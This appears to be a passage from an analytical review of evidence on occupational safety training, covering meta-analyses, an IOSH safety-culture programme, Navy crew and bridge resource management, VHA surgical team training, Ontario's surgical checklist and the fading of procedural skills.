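Bisbey and colleagues also found that effects were generally weaker when the training was meant to protect outsiders, such as patients or customers, rather than the staff themselves. A plausible reason is that staff who skip a precaution meant for others don't risk injury themselves and may never learn of the harm. If a nurse doesn't clean her hands, for example, a patient may fall ill days later, and nobody will trace the infection to her.

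The weaker effects of training that protects outsiders may have more to do with working conditions than with who bears the risk. Much of this training probably takes place in healthcare, where staff are short of time and have to repeat the same precaution dozens of times a shift. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare courses for the same staff, such as one on avoiding needle injuries and one on avoiding patient infections.

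The subject of the course made less difference. Technical training, such as how to isolate a machine, and non-technical training, such as communication, both contributed to safety, though by different mechanisms. So did courses that encouraged staff to pursue safety as a goal and courses that focused on preventing harm. Teaching people to speak up could therefore help, but an average over all non-technical courses cannot show how well any one of them works.

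### Compliance, participation and dangerous industries

Hutchinson and colleagues report separate averages for required and voluntary safety tasks. The table gives these averages as effect sizes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Outcome | Samples | All industries | Low-risk industries | High-risk industries |
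|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 44 | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.73) | 0.98 (0.57 to 1.38) | 0.38 (0.16 to 0.60) |
| Participation | 17 | 0.25 (0.07 to 0.43) | 0.74 (0.45 to 1.02) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.27) |
| Motivation | 9 | 0.78 (0.36 to 1.19) | 0.39 (−0.11 to 0.88) | 1.12 (0.64 to 1.60) |
| Climate | 60 | 0.32 (0.21 to 0.42) | 0.01 (−0.29 to 0.31) | 0.36 (0.25 to 0.47) |

Safety knowledge rose by 0.87, with no significant difference between the two groups of industries.

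The figure of 0.52 for compliance is closer to Bisbey's 0.61 for transfer than it looks. Bisbey's figure is a δ, which normally means it has been corrected for unreliable measurement. Hutchinson and his co-authors made no such correction, because too few studies reported how reliable their measures were. The correction divides *d* by the square root of the measure's reliability, so with a reliability of 0.75, 0.52 would become 0.60.

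Participation rose about half as much as compliance. Hutchinson and colleagues attribute this to voluntary acts taking more effort, but they warn that the intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real. They could not establish that training increased participation in high-risk industries, where a warning from a colleague could matter most. Participation includes both helping colleagues and challenging them, and a course could improve one without the other.

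Hutchinson and his co-authors had predicted the smaller gains in dangerous industries. They relied on Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep the danger they perceive at the level they are willing to accept. Drivers slow down in fog, for example. If workers in dangerous industries already take care without being told, a course has little left to improve.

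The meta-analysis did not test this explanation, because it did not compare how safely people worked before training. Other evidence suggests that staff in dangerous jobs often have plenty of room to improve. The intensive care staff in Hagel's study, for instance, often failed to clean their hands even while an observer watched. This does not refute the theory, because much of the risk from unwashed hands falls on patients, but it is a reason to check how safely people worked before training rather than assume they already worked safely. At the chemical plant, a crew that already padlocks 95 per cent of switches can gain at most five percentage points, but high initial standards would not explain a small gain by a crew that starts at 60 per cent.

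Based on risk homeostasis theory, the researchers also expected smaller gains in motivation and climate in high-risk industries, but they found larger ones. They explained this using Karl Weick's work on sensemaking, the process by which people interpret their surroundings together. Refinery workers accept a warning about explosions because it agrees with what they see every day. Office workers who hear that their workplace is dangerous may see little sign of it. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers adopted it after seeing the results, and the finding on motivation rests on nine samples with 510 people in total.

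Obstacles at work would explain both results. Workers in a dangerous industry may leave a course more motivated to work safely but return to the same production targets and supervisor, so their motivation would improve more than their behaviour. However, most of the studies that measured motivation did not measure compliance, so this difference may not exist within any one workplace.

Hutchinson and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that high-risk industries run longer courses. Training in those industries tended to be slightly longer, but its length in hours did not predict the size of any effect.

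### What the labels and averages conceal

The division into high and low risk is cruder than it sounds. Hutchinson and colleagues sorted industries by their main type of hazard, using a US government classification of injuries. They counted an industry as high-risk if its main hazard was violence, transport accidents, fires, explosions or harmful substances, and as low-risk if it was contact with objects and equipment, slips and falls, or overexertion. Healthcare counts as high-risk because staff face violence and harmful substances, while an industry where machines crush people's hands could count as low-risk. The 0.38 for compliance is an average over hospitals as well as heavy industry. Among the 49 samples that reported gender, only 34 per cent of participants were men, which suggests that refineries and railways do not dominate the evidence.

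Another concern is that 59 of the 100 samples had no control group. The researchers found no significant difference between samples with and without one, but their test was so imprecise that it could have missed a serious bias. For safety knowledge, they estimated a difference of 1.38 between the two designs, which was larger than the average effect of training but still not statistically significant. They acknowledge that most of their comparisons between groups of studies lacked statistical power.

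The variation between studies matters more than either problem. Between 88 and 96 per cent of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance in who took part. For compliance, the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.66 around the average of 0.52. If they follow a bell curve, about one in five is below zero, and the proportion is much the same for participation and climate. The studies also differed in what they measured and what else was going on, so this doesn't mean that one course in five makes people less safe. But the average is a poor forecast of the effect at any one plant. Industry risk explained 13 per cent of the differences between studies for compliance and 5 per cent for climate, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

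Two of the three studies that counted accidents or injuries had statistically significant results in favour of training. In a randomised trial in Chinese factories, participatory training reduced accidental injuries. In the other, people who had received safety education before starting work had fewer injuries in their first two years in a job. In the third study, a safety outreach course for carpenters in Washington State was associated with a fall in injury claims that could have been due to chance.

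### What randomised trials found

Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, found 22 trials published between 1996 and 2007 that randomly assigned workers or workplaces to training. They judged the trials too varied to average the results, so they graded the evidence on each outcome by the number and quality of the trials, the consistency of their results and the size of the effects.

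They called the evidence that training changes behaviour strong, based on six trials of good or fair quality with a median effect of 1.09. They called the evidence for an effect on health (symptoms, injuries and illnesses) insufficient. The median effect across five trials was −0.04, and the middle half of the results ranged from −0.25 to 0.06.

A median of 1.09 is about twice Hutchinson's average for compliance, but 11 of the 13 effect sizes behind it concern office ergonomics, such as posture and the arrangement of computer workstations. Six of those come from one Swedish study in which groups of computer users received three kinds of feedback, and each result has a large margin of error. The high median does not depend on that study, since taking a single median from each study gives a similar figure, 1.16. The other trials dealt with skin care in wet work, precautions against infection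 among nurses, and farm safety. None of them tested whether staff became more willing to challenge a manager. Adjusting a chair is also an unusually easy change to keep, because the worker does not have to repeat it.

The health result reflects a lack of good evidence and doesn't prove that training fails. The courses were short. Robson and colleagues could establish the number of sessions for 34 of them, and 23 of those had only one. In one trial, supermarket workers had 15 minutes of instruction in using box cutters, and the researchers compared injuries over the following year. The effect was 0.06, but few people would expect such brief instruction to do much more.

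Evidence on accidents from outside Robson's set of trials is slightly more encouraging. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a later systematic review, relies on two controlled studies of safety training. The box-cutter study found a modest reduction in injuries that was not statistically significant. The other found fewer accidents among Swedish telephone repair workers two years after training. Two studies of such different jobs do not settle the matter, but they give some reason to follow people for longer than a few months. In *Training promotes safer practices* (2012), Robson's institute, the Institute for Work & Health, sensibly advises employers to keep training workers as part of a larger safety programme and not to rely on training alone to prevent injuries.

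### The dispute over engaging methods

In 2006, Michael Burke and colleagues sorted 95 studies of safety training into three groups by how engaging the training was. The least engaging courses used lectures, videos and pamphlets. Moderately engaging ones added feedback or interactive instruction, and the most engaging had trainees watch the right behaviour and practise it. According to the summary in *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, more engaging courses produced larger gains in knowledge and did more to reduce accidents, illnesses and injuries. Burke and his colleagues judged the most engaging methods about three times as effective as the least engaging, but their results for behaviour at work were mixed.

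In *The Dread Factor* (2011), Burke and another group of colleagues reported that highly engaging training worked considerably better than less engaging training where an accident could be severe, but that the two worked about equally well where hazards were mild. Their explanation, to which the title refers, is that practice and discussion make people realise how badly they could be hurt, and this gives them a reason to learn.

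Robson and her co-authors used Burke's categories but reached a more cautious conclusion. The Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010), a summary of their review, reports only three trials of adequate quality that compared the effects of more and less engaging courses on behaviour. The differences were consistently small. For these comparisons, the team required only a quarter of the effect it required when comparing training with no training, which for behaviour meant a difference of 0.1. It concluded that there was too little evidence to prefer a single session of highly engaging training.

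The two groups of researchers compared different things. Burke's 2006 analysis mostly compared courses from different studies. An employer that pays for hands-on practice may also have better supervisors and newer equipment, and their effects would then be mistaken for effects of the teaching method. Robson's team wanted trials in which similar workers received different courses. In one, dairy farmers attended either a three-hour session on pesticides, with a demonstration and practice, or the standard meeting for renewing their licences. Such trials give a fairer comparison, but there were few of them, and most courses in the review were brief.

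If Burke is right about severe hazards, Robson's trials were also unlikely to show the advantage, because ten of the 22 dealt with ergonomics, where the usual harm is strain or pain rather than sudden death. Robson and her co-authors found strong evidence that training changes behaviour, but it came from six trials, and they classed the training as highly engaging in five of them and moderately engaging in the sixth. The evidence is therefore about courses with practice or interaction, and an employer cannot assume that it applies to a lecture or a video.

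The case for practice seems good enough to act on for a dangerous procedure such as isolation. The trainer has to watch each worker carry out the procedure anyway to know whether they can. The case is weaker for mild hazards, where a short explanation may work as well at lower cost.

### What newer reviews add

In *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, Ricci, Chiesi and colleagues (2016) continued Robson's work with 28 studies from 2007 to 2014. They found strong effects on attitudes and beliefs, medium effects on behaviour and small effects on health. Classroom training, the most common method, produced no significant gain in knowledge, and its effects were weaker on behaviour than on attitudes, and weakest on health. These classroom results support Burke's doubts about lectures.

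Ricci and colleagues' method probably makes training look better than it is. When a study tested more than one version of a course, they used the version that had worked best, which tends to select results that were good by chance as well as good courses. Only seven of their 28 studies were randomised trials with a control group. The samples ranged from 8 people to 2,375, with a median of 94.

Later research on training methods often measures workers' awareness and attitudes rather than how they work afterwards. For example, *Virtual learning environment and its relationship with worker characteristics* describes a survey in which Canadian workers who had received both active and passive training reported being more aware of safety and feeling more able to act on it. The paper also cites a study of compulsory training for construction workers, whose average attitude score rose by just 3.78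 per cent.

The quality of studies has not improved much either. RAND Europe examined 53 reviews published since 2015, including 12 on education and training, for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025). Reviewers who assessed the quality of the original studies generally rated it poor to moderate. Most studies were short, and few measured accidents or injuries. The foundation concluded that the evidence did not allow general statements about what works in occupational safety. One review it cites, which is relevant to culture training, found larger effects for measures aimed at a group or organisation than for those aimed at individuals.

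All these reviews share studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The foundation notes that only three of 90 evaluations of safety training measured accidents or injuries. Hutchinson and his co-authors reported the same two numbers, so the foundation is probably repeating their finding rather than confirming it independently.

### How much of the change is only on paper?

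Some of the behaviour in these averages was reported by the workers themselves. Hutchinson and colleagues give "I use the correct procedures and regulations" as part of a typical survey item for compliance. Trained workers may have learned what to answer without changing what they do, and a control group does not remove this bias because only the trained group has been taught the answers.

None of the averages above separates observed behaviour from self-reported behaviour, so we can't tell exactly how much of the effect is exaggeration. There are reasons to think it is not the whole effect. When a trial had both kinds of measure, Robson and colleagues used ratings by clinicians or outside observers rather than workers' own accounts, and their median was still large. Participation also rose less than compliance, even though it is easy to exaggerate because few people can check whether someone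 "put in extra effort" for safety. Self-reports can also understate improvement. A worker who learns on the course what proper isolation involves may realise that he has been doing it badly and give himself a lower score than before.

By a rough calculation, a plant that starts with padlocks on 70 per cent of its switches would reach about 86 per cent with Hutchinson's average for compliance, 0.52. If half the samples relied on self-report and a third of their gain was exaggeration, the true average would be 0.43 and the plant would reach 84 per cent. If every sample relied on self-report and half the gain was exaggeration, it would reach 79 per cent. Results vary much more between studies than between these estimates. One standard deviation either side of the average covers results from 64 per cent, which is worse than before the course, to 95 per cent.

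## What happened when companies, flight crews and surgical teams were trained and followed up?

An average over many courses shows little about what the trainers did, who took part or what else changed at the time. Programmes that researchers followed for months or years provide some of this detail. One of them was training meant to build a positive safety culture, and it resembles the chemical plant's afternoon session more closely than most. The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH), the British professional body for safety specialists, paid for the study. *The effectiveness of training in promoting a positive OSH culture* (Clarke and Flitcroft, 2013) describes the training and three surveys of the staff (OSH stands for occupational safety and health).

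### A culture programme in ten companies

All ten companies were in north-west England. Seven were small or medium-sized, from a family-owned chemical firm with 30 employees to a construction firm with 245, and three were larger. Of the ten, three were in manufacturing, three in construction, two in chemicals and two in services.

Each company adapted a common package to its own needs. Employees had workbooks on subjects such as housekeeping and manual handling, and learned to report near misses and analyse the hazards of their jobs. Managers attended workshops on leading by example and asking for employees' suggestions. The package also included a yearly safety appraisal. After each survey, the researchers sent every company a report on its own scores.

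In the surveys, employees rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Thirty-two statements covered safety climate and related matters, and seven, such as "I follow all safety rules and procedures when carrying out my job", covered behaviour. Managers answered a shorter questionnaire about safety climate and their own leadership style. The table shows the average scores and the effect size of the change from the first survey to the third.

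| Measure | First survey | Second survey | Third survey | Change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate, employees | 5.12 | 5.23 | 5.25 | 0.16 |
| Work environment | 3.67 | 4.67 | 4.72 | 0.77 |
| Managers' commitment to safety, as employees saw it | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 | 0.00 |
| Support from co-workers | 5.48 | 5.23 | 4.96 | −0.40 |
| Safety motivation | 5.61 | 5.77 | 6.02 | 0.45 |
| Safety knowledge | 5.90 | 5.72 | 5.90 | 0.00 |
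| Compliance | 5.73 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 0.06 |
| Participation | 5.38 | 5.40 | 5.63 | 0.27 |
| Safety climate, managers | 5.39 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 0.10 |

Participation rose more than compliance, the reverse of the pattern in Hutchinson and colleagues' averages. Clarke and Flitcroft point out that compliance was already high. But scores on a separate set of questions about involvement, such as whether employees often gave ideas and suggestions on safety, hardly changed (4.47 at first and 4.45 at the end). So employees reported doing more voluntary safety tasks but not making more suggestions, and making suggestions is closer to speaking up.

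Managers' ratings of themselves improved more than their employees' ratings of them. By the third survey, managers rated themselves higher on challenging assumptions about safety and inviting suggestions (6.12, up from 5.76), but employees saw no change in how much their managers cared about safety. The managers may have changed in ways that the employees' survey questions didn't measure, or they may only have learned in the workshop how good leaders describe themselves.

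The largest gain by far was in the work environment, where a typical item was "My workplace is sometimes a high risk area". Housekeeping was one of the workbook subjects, so the companies may just have become tidier, which would be a real benefit but not the same as a change in shared habits. The gain in motivation is hard to interpret because answers to the three motivation items were barely consistent with one another in the first survey (their reliability was 0.39, and researchers usually want at least 0.7).

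### Who answered the questionnaires

Nineteen companies agreed to take part, but nine withdrew after the researchers sent out the first questionnaire. Some were short of money and staff in the recession, one group was tired of research after an earlier project, and some larger firms could not get their unions' consent. The companies that stayed probably had more time for safety or more interest in it. The results are therefore a better guide to what willing companies can achieve than to what would happen if a regulator made every company run the programme.

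In the ten companies, more people answered the third survey than the first, whereas replies dwindle in most long studies. Of 1,507 employees, 572 answered the first survey (38 per cent), 505 the second (33 per cent) and 739 the third (49 per cent). Of 288 managers, 126 answered the first and 165 each of the others. Fewer than half of the employees answered each survey, and because the questionnaires were anonymous, the averages compare whoever replied each time. The employees who answered the second and third surveys could in principle be entirely different people, since the two surveys together drew fewer replies than there were employees.

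The rise in the average participation score between those two surveys, from 5.40 to 5.63, could in principle come entirely from a change in who answered. If all 505 employees from the second survey answered again exactly as before, the other 234 would have had to average about 6.1 to produce it. That is a large difference between colleagues, but people who are keen on safety may also be more willing to fill in a safety questionnaire once a project is well known and popular.

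The changing mix of respondents hid some of the improvement in employees' climate scores. These scores rose by 0.20 in the smaller companies and 0.21 in the larger ones, but by only 0.13 overall. This can happen only if a growing share of the replies came from the larger companies, where scores were lower throughout. Managers' scores in the third survey averaged 5.69 in the smaller companies and 5.46 in the larger ones, but the overall average was also 5.46. Unless almost no managers from the smaller companies replied, at least one of these numbers is wrong.

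Employees' climate scores rose in eight of the ten companies, stayed level in one and fell in one, so the direction of change is fairly credible despite the missing replies. The missing replies do make the size of any change in behaviour uncertain, and the changes found were small.

### Fewer injuries, but compared with what?

Clarke and Flitcroft report that minor injuries fell by an average of 22 per cent. In total, the companies recorded 391 minor injuries in the year after the first survey and 308 in the year after the second, a fall too large to be easily explained by chance. However, most of the first year came after the training had begun, so the figures compare an earlier stage of the programme with a later one. They give little indication of how many injuries there would have been without the programme.

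Any improvement seems to have been slow. The companies recorded 35 injuries a month in the first two months, which were before the training according to the project's timetable. They recorded 32 a month over the next ten months and just under 26 a month in the following year.

The way companies recorded injuries may also have changed. Most managers reported ten or fewer minor injuries for the year before the project. In the year after the first survey, eight of the ten companies recorded more than 20. Either the managers had guessed badly or the companies had started to record injuries they used to ignore. The second explanation is plausible because the training covered accident reporting. If staff then became less diligent about reporting, the count would have fallen in the second year even if no one was safer.

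No untrained companies took part, so the recession's effect on injuries over the same period is unknown. Companies with fewer orders have fewer people doing hurried work and fewer new recruits, and both would tend to reduce injuries. Injuries also fell by 23 per cent in the company where employees' view of the safety climate got worse. One company with about 20 injuries a year is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that a better climate caused the fall in injuries.

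The summary puts the follow-up surveys 12 and 24 months after the training, but the project's timetable has the training in month 5 and the surveys in months 11 and 21, which is 6 and 16 months later. The timetable also includes a second round of training in month 15, although the report says elsewhere that no further training took place after the first round. If the second round took place, it came six months before the only survey in which participation rose, and it may have helped the gains in climate last.

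### Crew resource management in 16 studies

CRM training has been studied for longer, and much of the research includes observed behaviour. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations. Participants reacted well to the courses. The average effect on knowledge (four studies) was 0.59, which is medium by convention. The effects on attitudes (nine studies) and behaviour were large (0.8 or more).

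A large effect on behaviour is more than we would expect from the meta-analyses of general safety training. This may be because evaluators often score crews in a simulator soon after a CRM course, whereas Bisbey and colleagues' average of 0.61 for transfer includes people who had returned to ordinary work.

Sixteen studies is also a small number for a method that airlines, armed forces and hospitals have used since the 1980s. A meta-analysis can include only studies that report enough statistics to calculate an effect size, and researchers are more likely to publish encouraging results than disappointing ones.

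Reviews across several industries found little evidence on whether crew resource management (CRM) training reduced accidents. The US Navy was well placed to provide evidence because it had trained its pilots in CRM since the late 1980s and investigated every serious crash.

### The US Navy's pilots

Every naval aviator has classroom training in crew resource management (CRM) each year and an assessment by a CRM instructor in an aircraft or simulator. Eight studies, most from the 1990s, found that aviators liked the training and learned from it, and five studies found better teamwork immediately after a course. Excluding one later study, the studies averaged only 49 participants, most of whom flew helicopters.

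O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, set out to test the mature programme across the whole of naval aviation. To measure reactions, they used 51,570 answers to one item in a safety survey, collected between 2000 and 2008. In about 83 per cent of these answers, respondents agreed that their squadron's CRM programme was helping to improve performance and safety. Approval was no stronger than in the survey as a whole, where 85 per cent of answers were equally favourable.

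The answers from fighter and attack crews are more informative because they changed. These crews were less enthusiastic than others at the start of the decade but held similar views from 2003 onwards. O'Connor and colleagues credit the improvement to the Navy's decision to adapt the course to their kind of flying, which it began doing in 2000. The timing fits, but other events in those years, including two wars, could also have changed the fighter squadrons' views.

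Aviators also did reasonably well on a short test of CRM knowledge, answering 73 per cent of the questions correctly on average without having prepared. Nearly half got the question on situation awareness wrong, and nearly half got the one on decision-making wrong. Problems with either are common factors in crashes. On a questionnaire about attitudes, the aviators supported open communication and shared responsibility. But they tended to believe that they performed as well in an emergency as at any other time, while recognising that stress affected their colleagues. A pilot who believes this has less reason to ask for help in an emergency.

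None of these measures covers what crews did in the air. O'Connor and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that the Navy adopt behavioural markers like those in NOTECHS. There was also no untrained group, because the Navy trains everyone from flight school onwards. Withholding the course from some squadrons would have been hard to justify because earlier studies had favoured it.

### Why the crash records could not settle the matter

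O'Connor and colleagues examined 238 serious mishaps involving fighters, attack aircraft and helicopters between 1997 and 2007. Each mishap destroyed the aircraft, caused more than a million dollars in damage, or killed or permanently disabled someone. To test whether the yearly numbers varied more than they would if the underlying rate had stayed constant, the researchers simulated the 11 years 10,000 times, using a constant rate and the real number of flying hours, and compared the spread of the simulated numbers with that of the real ones. They could not show that the rate had changed for either the fighters and attack aircraft or the helicopters.

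The test could not have shown that CRM did nothing for safety, because the Navy's pilots had been taking CRM courses for about a decade when the records began. If the training had cut crashes by a third in its early years and the benefit had lasted, the crash rate would have been steady from 1997 to 2007, at a lower level than before the training.

There were also few mishaps, about 13 a year for fighter and attack aircraft and 9 for helicopters. Even with both groups combined, mishaps would have had to fall by roughly a third for a comparison of the first five years with the last five to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, assuming similar flying hours. The researchers' own test was probably less sensitive to a gradual decline because it used the spread of the yearly numbers and ignored their order, so a rate that fell slightly every year could look much like one that went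 up and down at random.

The share of mishaps that involve poor teamwork is not a reliable measure of whether training works, because it also rises when other causes become less common. Investigators found at least one CRM failure in 69 per cent of the 238 mishaps, compared with 56 per cent in an earlier study of 1990 to 1996 and 45 per cent in one of 1986 to 1990. The Navy spent more on teamwork training over this time, but the rise doesn't necessarily mean that teamwork got worse. If 56 of every 100 mishaps involve a CRM failure and better engineering then halves the other 44, the share rises to 72 per cent although the number of mishaps with a CRM failure is the same. Investigators who have taken CRM courses may also be quicker to notice poor teamwork in a crash report.

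Among earlier studies of naval crashes, one found fewer crew errors after CRM training and another found no change. Over the same period, the Navy introduced new aircraft, retired old ones and retrained its pilots for different missions. Because so many things could have affected so few crashes, the records can't show whether the course was useful. Scores from audits of normal flights would have shown much sooner whether crews behaved differently after the training, though that is a narrower question.

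### A course for ship's officers

In 2006 the Navy introduced a similar course, called bridge resource management, for the officers who run its ships. It adapted the course from a civilian one based on aviation research. The course took about 34 hours, including 20 in a ship simulator and one on communication.

O'Connor (2011), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of bridge resource management training*, compared 142 junior officers who had taken the course with 24 who had not. On a ten-item test, the trained officers answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly and the untrained officers 50 per cent. Their attitudes to stress, communication and command were also similar, with effect sizes between 0.03 and 0.29. None of the differences was statistically significant.

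Only 24 officers were untrained, so the lack of a significant difference in knowledge is weak evidence that the training had no effect. The effect size was 0.44, and by a rough calculation the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 0.9, a range that includes the average of 0.59 for CRM courses. The results for attitudes count more against the training, because the same calculation puts even the most favourable of them below about 0.7, whereas the meta-analysis found a large effect on attitudes.

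O'Connor blames the course's borrowed content. The course was not built around a study of the mistakes naval officers make on the bridge, and it did not explicitly cover most of the topics in his test, which included stress, fatigue and situation awareness. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that an officer could have learned everything the course taught about planning a voyage and gained nothing on a test about fatigue. The study may have shown that the Navy chose the wrong topics rather than that it taught them badly.

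The comparison has other gaps. The officers were not randomly assigned to the course, and nobody recorded how long ago they had taken it, so an early gain could have faded. Nobody scored their conduct on the bridge either, although simulator exercises presumably meant to improve it made up more than half the course. Accident records could not replace those scores, because investigators had listed the cause of 65 per cent of 111 major ship mishaps as unknown.

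O'Connor summarises a more favourable result from a civilian shipping programme. Over four years, accidents fell from one per 30 ship-years to one per 90, and insurance premiums fell by 15 per cent. The finding appeared in a conference paper, and without a comparison fleet it is impossible to separate the effect of the training from that of newer ships, better equipment or luck.

### Surgical teams in veterans' hospitals

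Researchers have a better chance of detecting whether training affects deaths in surgery than in aviation, because hospitals perform many thousands of operations and a measurable share of patients die. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, introduced a team training programme based on CRM. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) evaluated it in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*.

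Each hospital spent about two months preparing with the programme's staff. It then closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to use a checklist to guide briefings before each operation and debriefings afterwards. For the following year, the programme's staff interviewed each team every quarter, coached it and discussed the obstacles it faced.

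The study covered 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals between 2006 and 2008. The yearly death rate fell by 18 per cent at the 74 hospitals that had gone through the training and by 7 per cent at the 34 that had not yet done so, though the smaller fall could have been due to chance. When the researchers matched trained hospitals with similar untrained ones, deaths had declined about 50 per cent more steeply in the trained group. Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

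This is stronger evidence than the IOSH study or the Navy's, because it has both a comparison group and an outcome that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the course. The main objection is that the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, they had 17 deaths per 1,000 operations at the beginning, compared with 15 in the untrained hospitals, and both groups finished at 14. Part of the trained hospitals' larger fall may therefore be a return to normal after an unusually bad year.

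The difference between the two groups is also less certain than the separate results suggest. Deaths fell by 18 per cent in the trained group and 7 per cent in the other, which implies that training reduced deaths by about 12 per cent beyond the general trend. But a rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a range from a 25 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase. The matched comparison was statistically significant, so the case for a benefit depends partly on how well the matching worked. Hospitals did not enter the programme in a random order, and those ready to train early may have been improving in other ways.

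### Ontario's checklist

The Canadian province of Ontario tried something simpler on a larger scale, a surgical safety checklist. The checklist prompts the team to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies at set points before, during and after surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after eight hospitals in several countries adopted one. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported nearly universal use.

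*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months afterwards. Across 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations, the adjusted risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

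| | Veterans Health Administration | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| What hospitals received | Preparation, a day of team training with a checklist, a year of coaching | A checklist and a duty to report its use |
| Comparison | 74 trained hospitals and 34 not yet trained | 101 hospitals before and after adoption |
| Operations | 182,409 | 215,711 |
| Deaths per 1,000 before | 17 (trained), 15 (untrained) | 7.1 |
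| Deaths per 1,000 after | 14 (both groups) | 6.5 |

The most common objection to the Ontario study is that reported use of the checklist may have been a poor measure of actual use. In an editorial published with the study, *The Checklist Conundrum*, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the most likely reason for the disappointing result was that many teams had not really used the checklist. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is scrubbing and nobody is listening. The hospitals supplied the figures themselves and knew the public would see them, so their reports resemble the attendance records at the chemical plant. Nobody observed a sample of operations across the province to check the reports.

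A second weakness is that the follow-up lasted only three months, which may be too short for a team to get used to a new routine. Leape thought that proper adoption takes much longer. In a longer study, however, other changes in surgery would have had more time to affect the results.

The study's results are also consistent with a worthwhile benefit. The odds of death fell by 9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. The 18 per cent fall in the VHA's trained hospitals lies just inside that interval. But the 9 per cent fall is close to the 7 per cent fall in deaths in the VHA's untrained hospitals, so a general improvement in surgery could account for all of it. A halving of deaths, as in the eight-hospital study, is very unlikely in Ontario, but the results cannot distinguish a modest effect from none.

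### What the stronger results have in common

The VHA's programme did several things that Ontario's mandate did not. Whole teams trained together, so a nurse who questioned a surgeon was speaking to someone who had heard the same advice. The VHA tied the training to a routine at a fixed point in the working day, which gave people an occasion to speak. Someone also followed up every quarter to ask how it was going. The IOSH programme had some of these features, including training for managers and regular reports to each company. The Navy's fighter crews viewed CRM more favourably after the Navy adapted it to their work.

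Training plausibly works better when it fits the job, reaches the people in charge and continues after the course. The comparison between the VHA and Ontario is consistent with this but cannot establish it, because the two programmes differed in their patients, whose risk of death was more than twice as high in the VHA, and in the length of follow-up and the method of comparison. Any of these could explain a difference between their results, and the results overlap.

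Even if the VHA's programme did save lives, nobody knows which part of it did so. The coaching may have kept the briefings going, or the day of training may have been enough. The checklist may have worked because teams used it properly, in which case an Ontario hospital could get the same benefit by making sure its own teams did too. Relying on any one part would be risky, since the bridge course's 20 hours in a simulator did not noticeably change officers' attitudes.

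The more favourable studies also share two weaknesses. The people who designed the IOSH training evaluated it themselves, and the VHA assessed its own programme. Neither study assigned companies or hospitals to training at random. These weaknesses don't justify dismissing the studies, but differences in method may explain some of the gap between encouraging and discouraging results.

A fairer test would assign hospitals at random to a checklist alone, a checklist with a day of team training, or both plus a year of coaching. Deaths would be an impractical measure, because detecting a further fall from 14 to 12.6 deaths per 1,000 would take about 105,000 operations in each group, and more after allowing for similarities between patients at the same hospital. Observers could instead score whether teams held their briefings, whether everyone stopped to listen and whether junior staff raised concerns.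 A few hundred operations in each group, spread over enough hospitals, could reveal a difference of about ten percentage points in how often those things happened.

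## How quickly do the effects of training fade?

People who learn a practical procedure and then stop using it lose about half of what they gained within 6 to 13 months. This estimate comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that pooled 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, comparing performance at the end of training with performance after a period without use. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy, and by 0.06 a month for speed and for measures that mixed the two. Half the gain was lost after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

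It is tempting to work out the size of the original gain from the two accuracy figures. A loss of 0.08 a month for 6.5 months comes to 0.52, and doubling that gives a gain of 1.04. A straight line would remove 0.96 of this in a year, leaving almost nothing. But this calculation assumes that the line starts from the level people reached in training, and it actually starts lower. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the doctoral research behind the paper, found an average gain in accuracy of 1.49 and a loss of 0.25 before any time had passed:

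loss = 0.25 + 0.08 × months

At 6.5 months the loss is 0.77, about half of the original gain of 1.49. After a year the loss is about 1.2, which leaves about a fifth of the gain. At the chemical plant, a worker who was average at the emergency shutdown on the last day of the course would do better a year later than only about 12 per cent of people who had just finished it.

Both works cover only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. Tatel excluded tests in which people recite the steps or choose the right answer from a list. The rates are therefore relevant to the emergency shutdown, but we can't use them to predict how long a worker will stay willing to challenge a supervisor.

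### Why a straight line may mislead

The figure for a whole year depends on a few long studies. Of the 493 follow-up periods in Tatel's main dataset, 44 per cent were shorter than a week. Only 29 were longer than six months, and 14 of those were longer than a year. Tatel also tried curves, which fitted no better than a straight line for speed and mixed measures. Curves fitted better for accuracy, but they would have meant that people eventually start to improve without practice, so Tatel kept the line.

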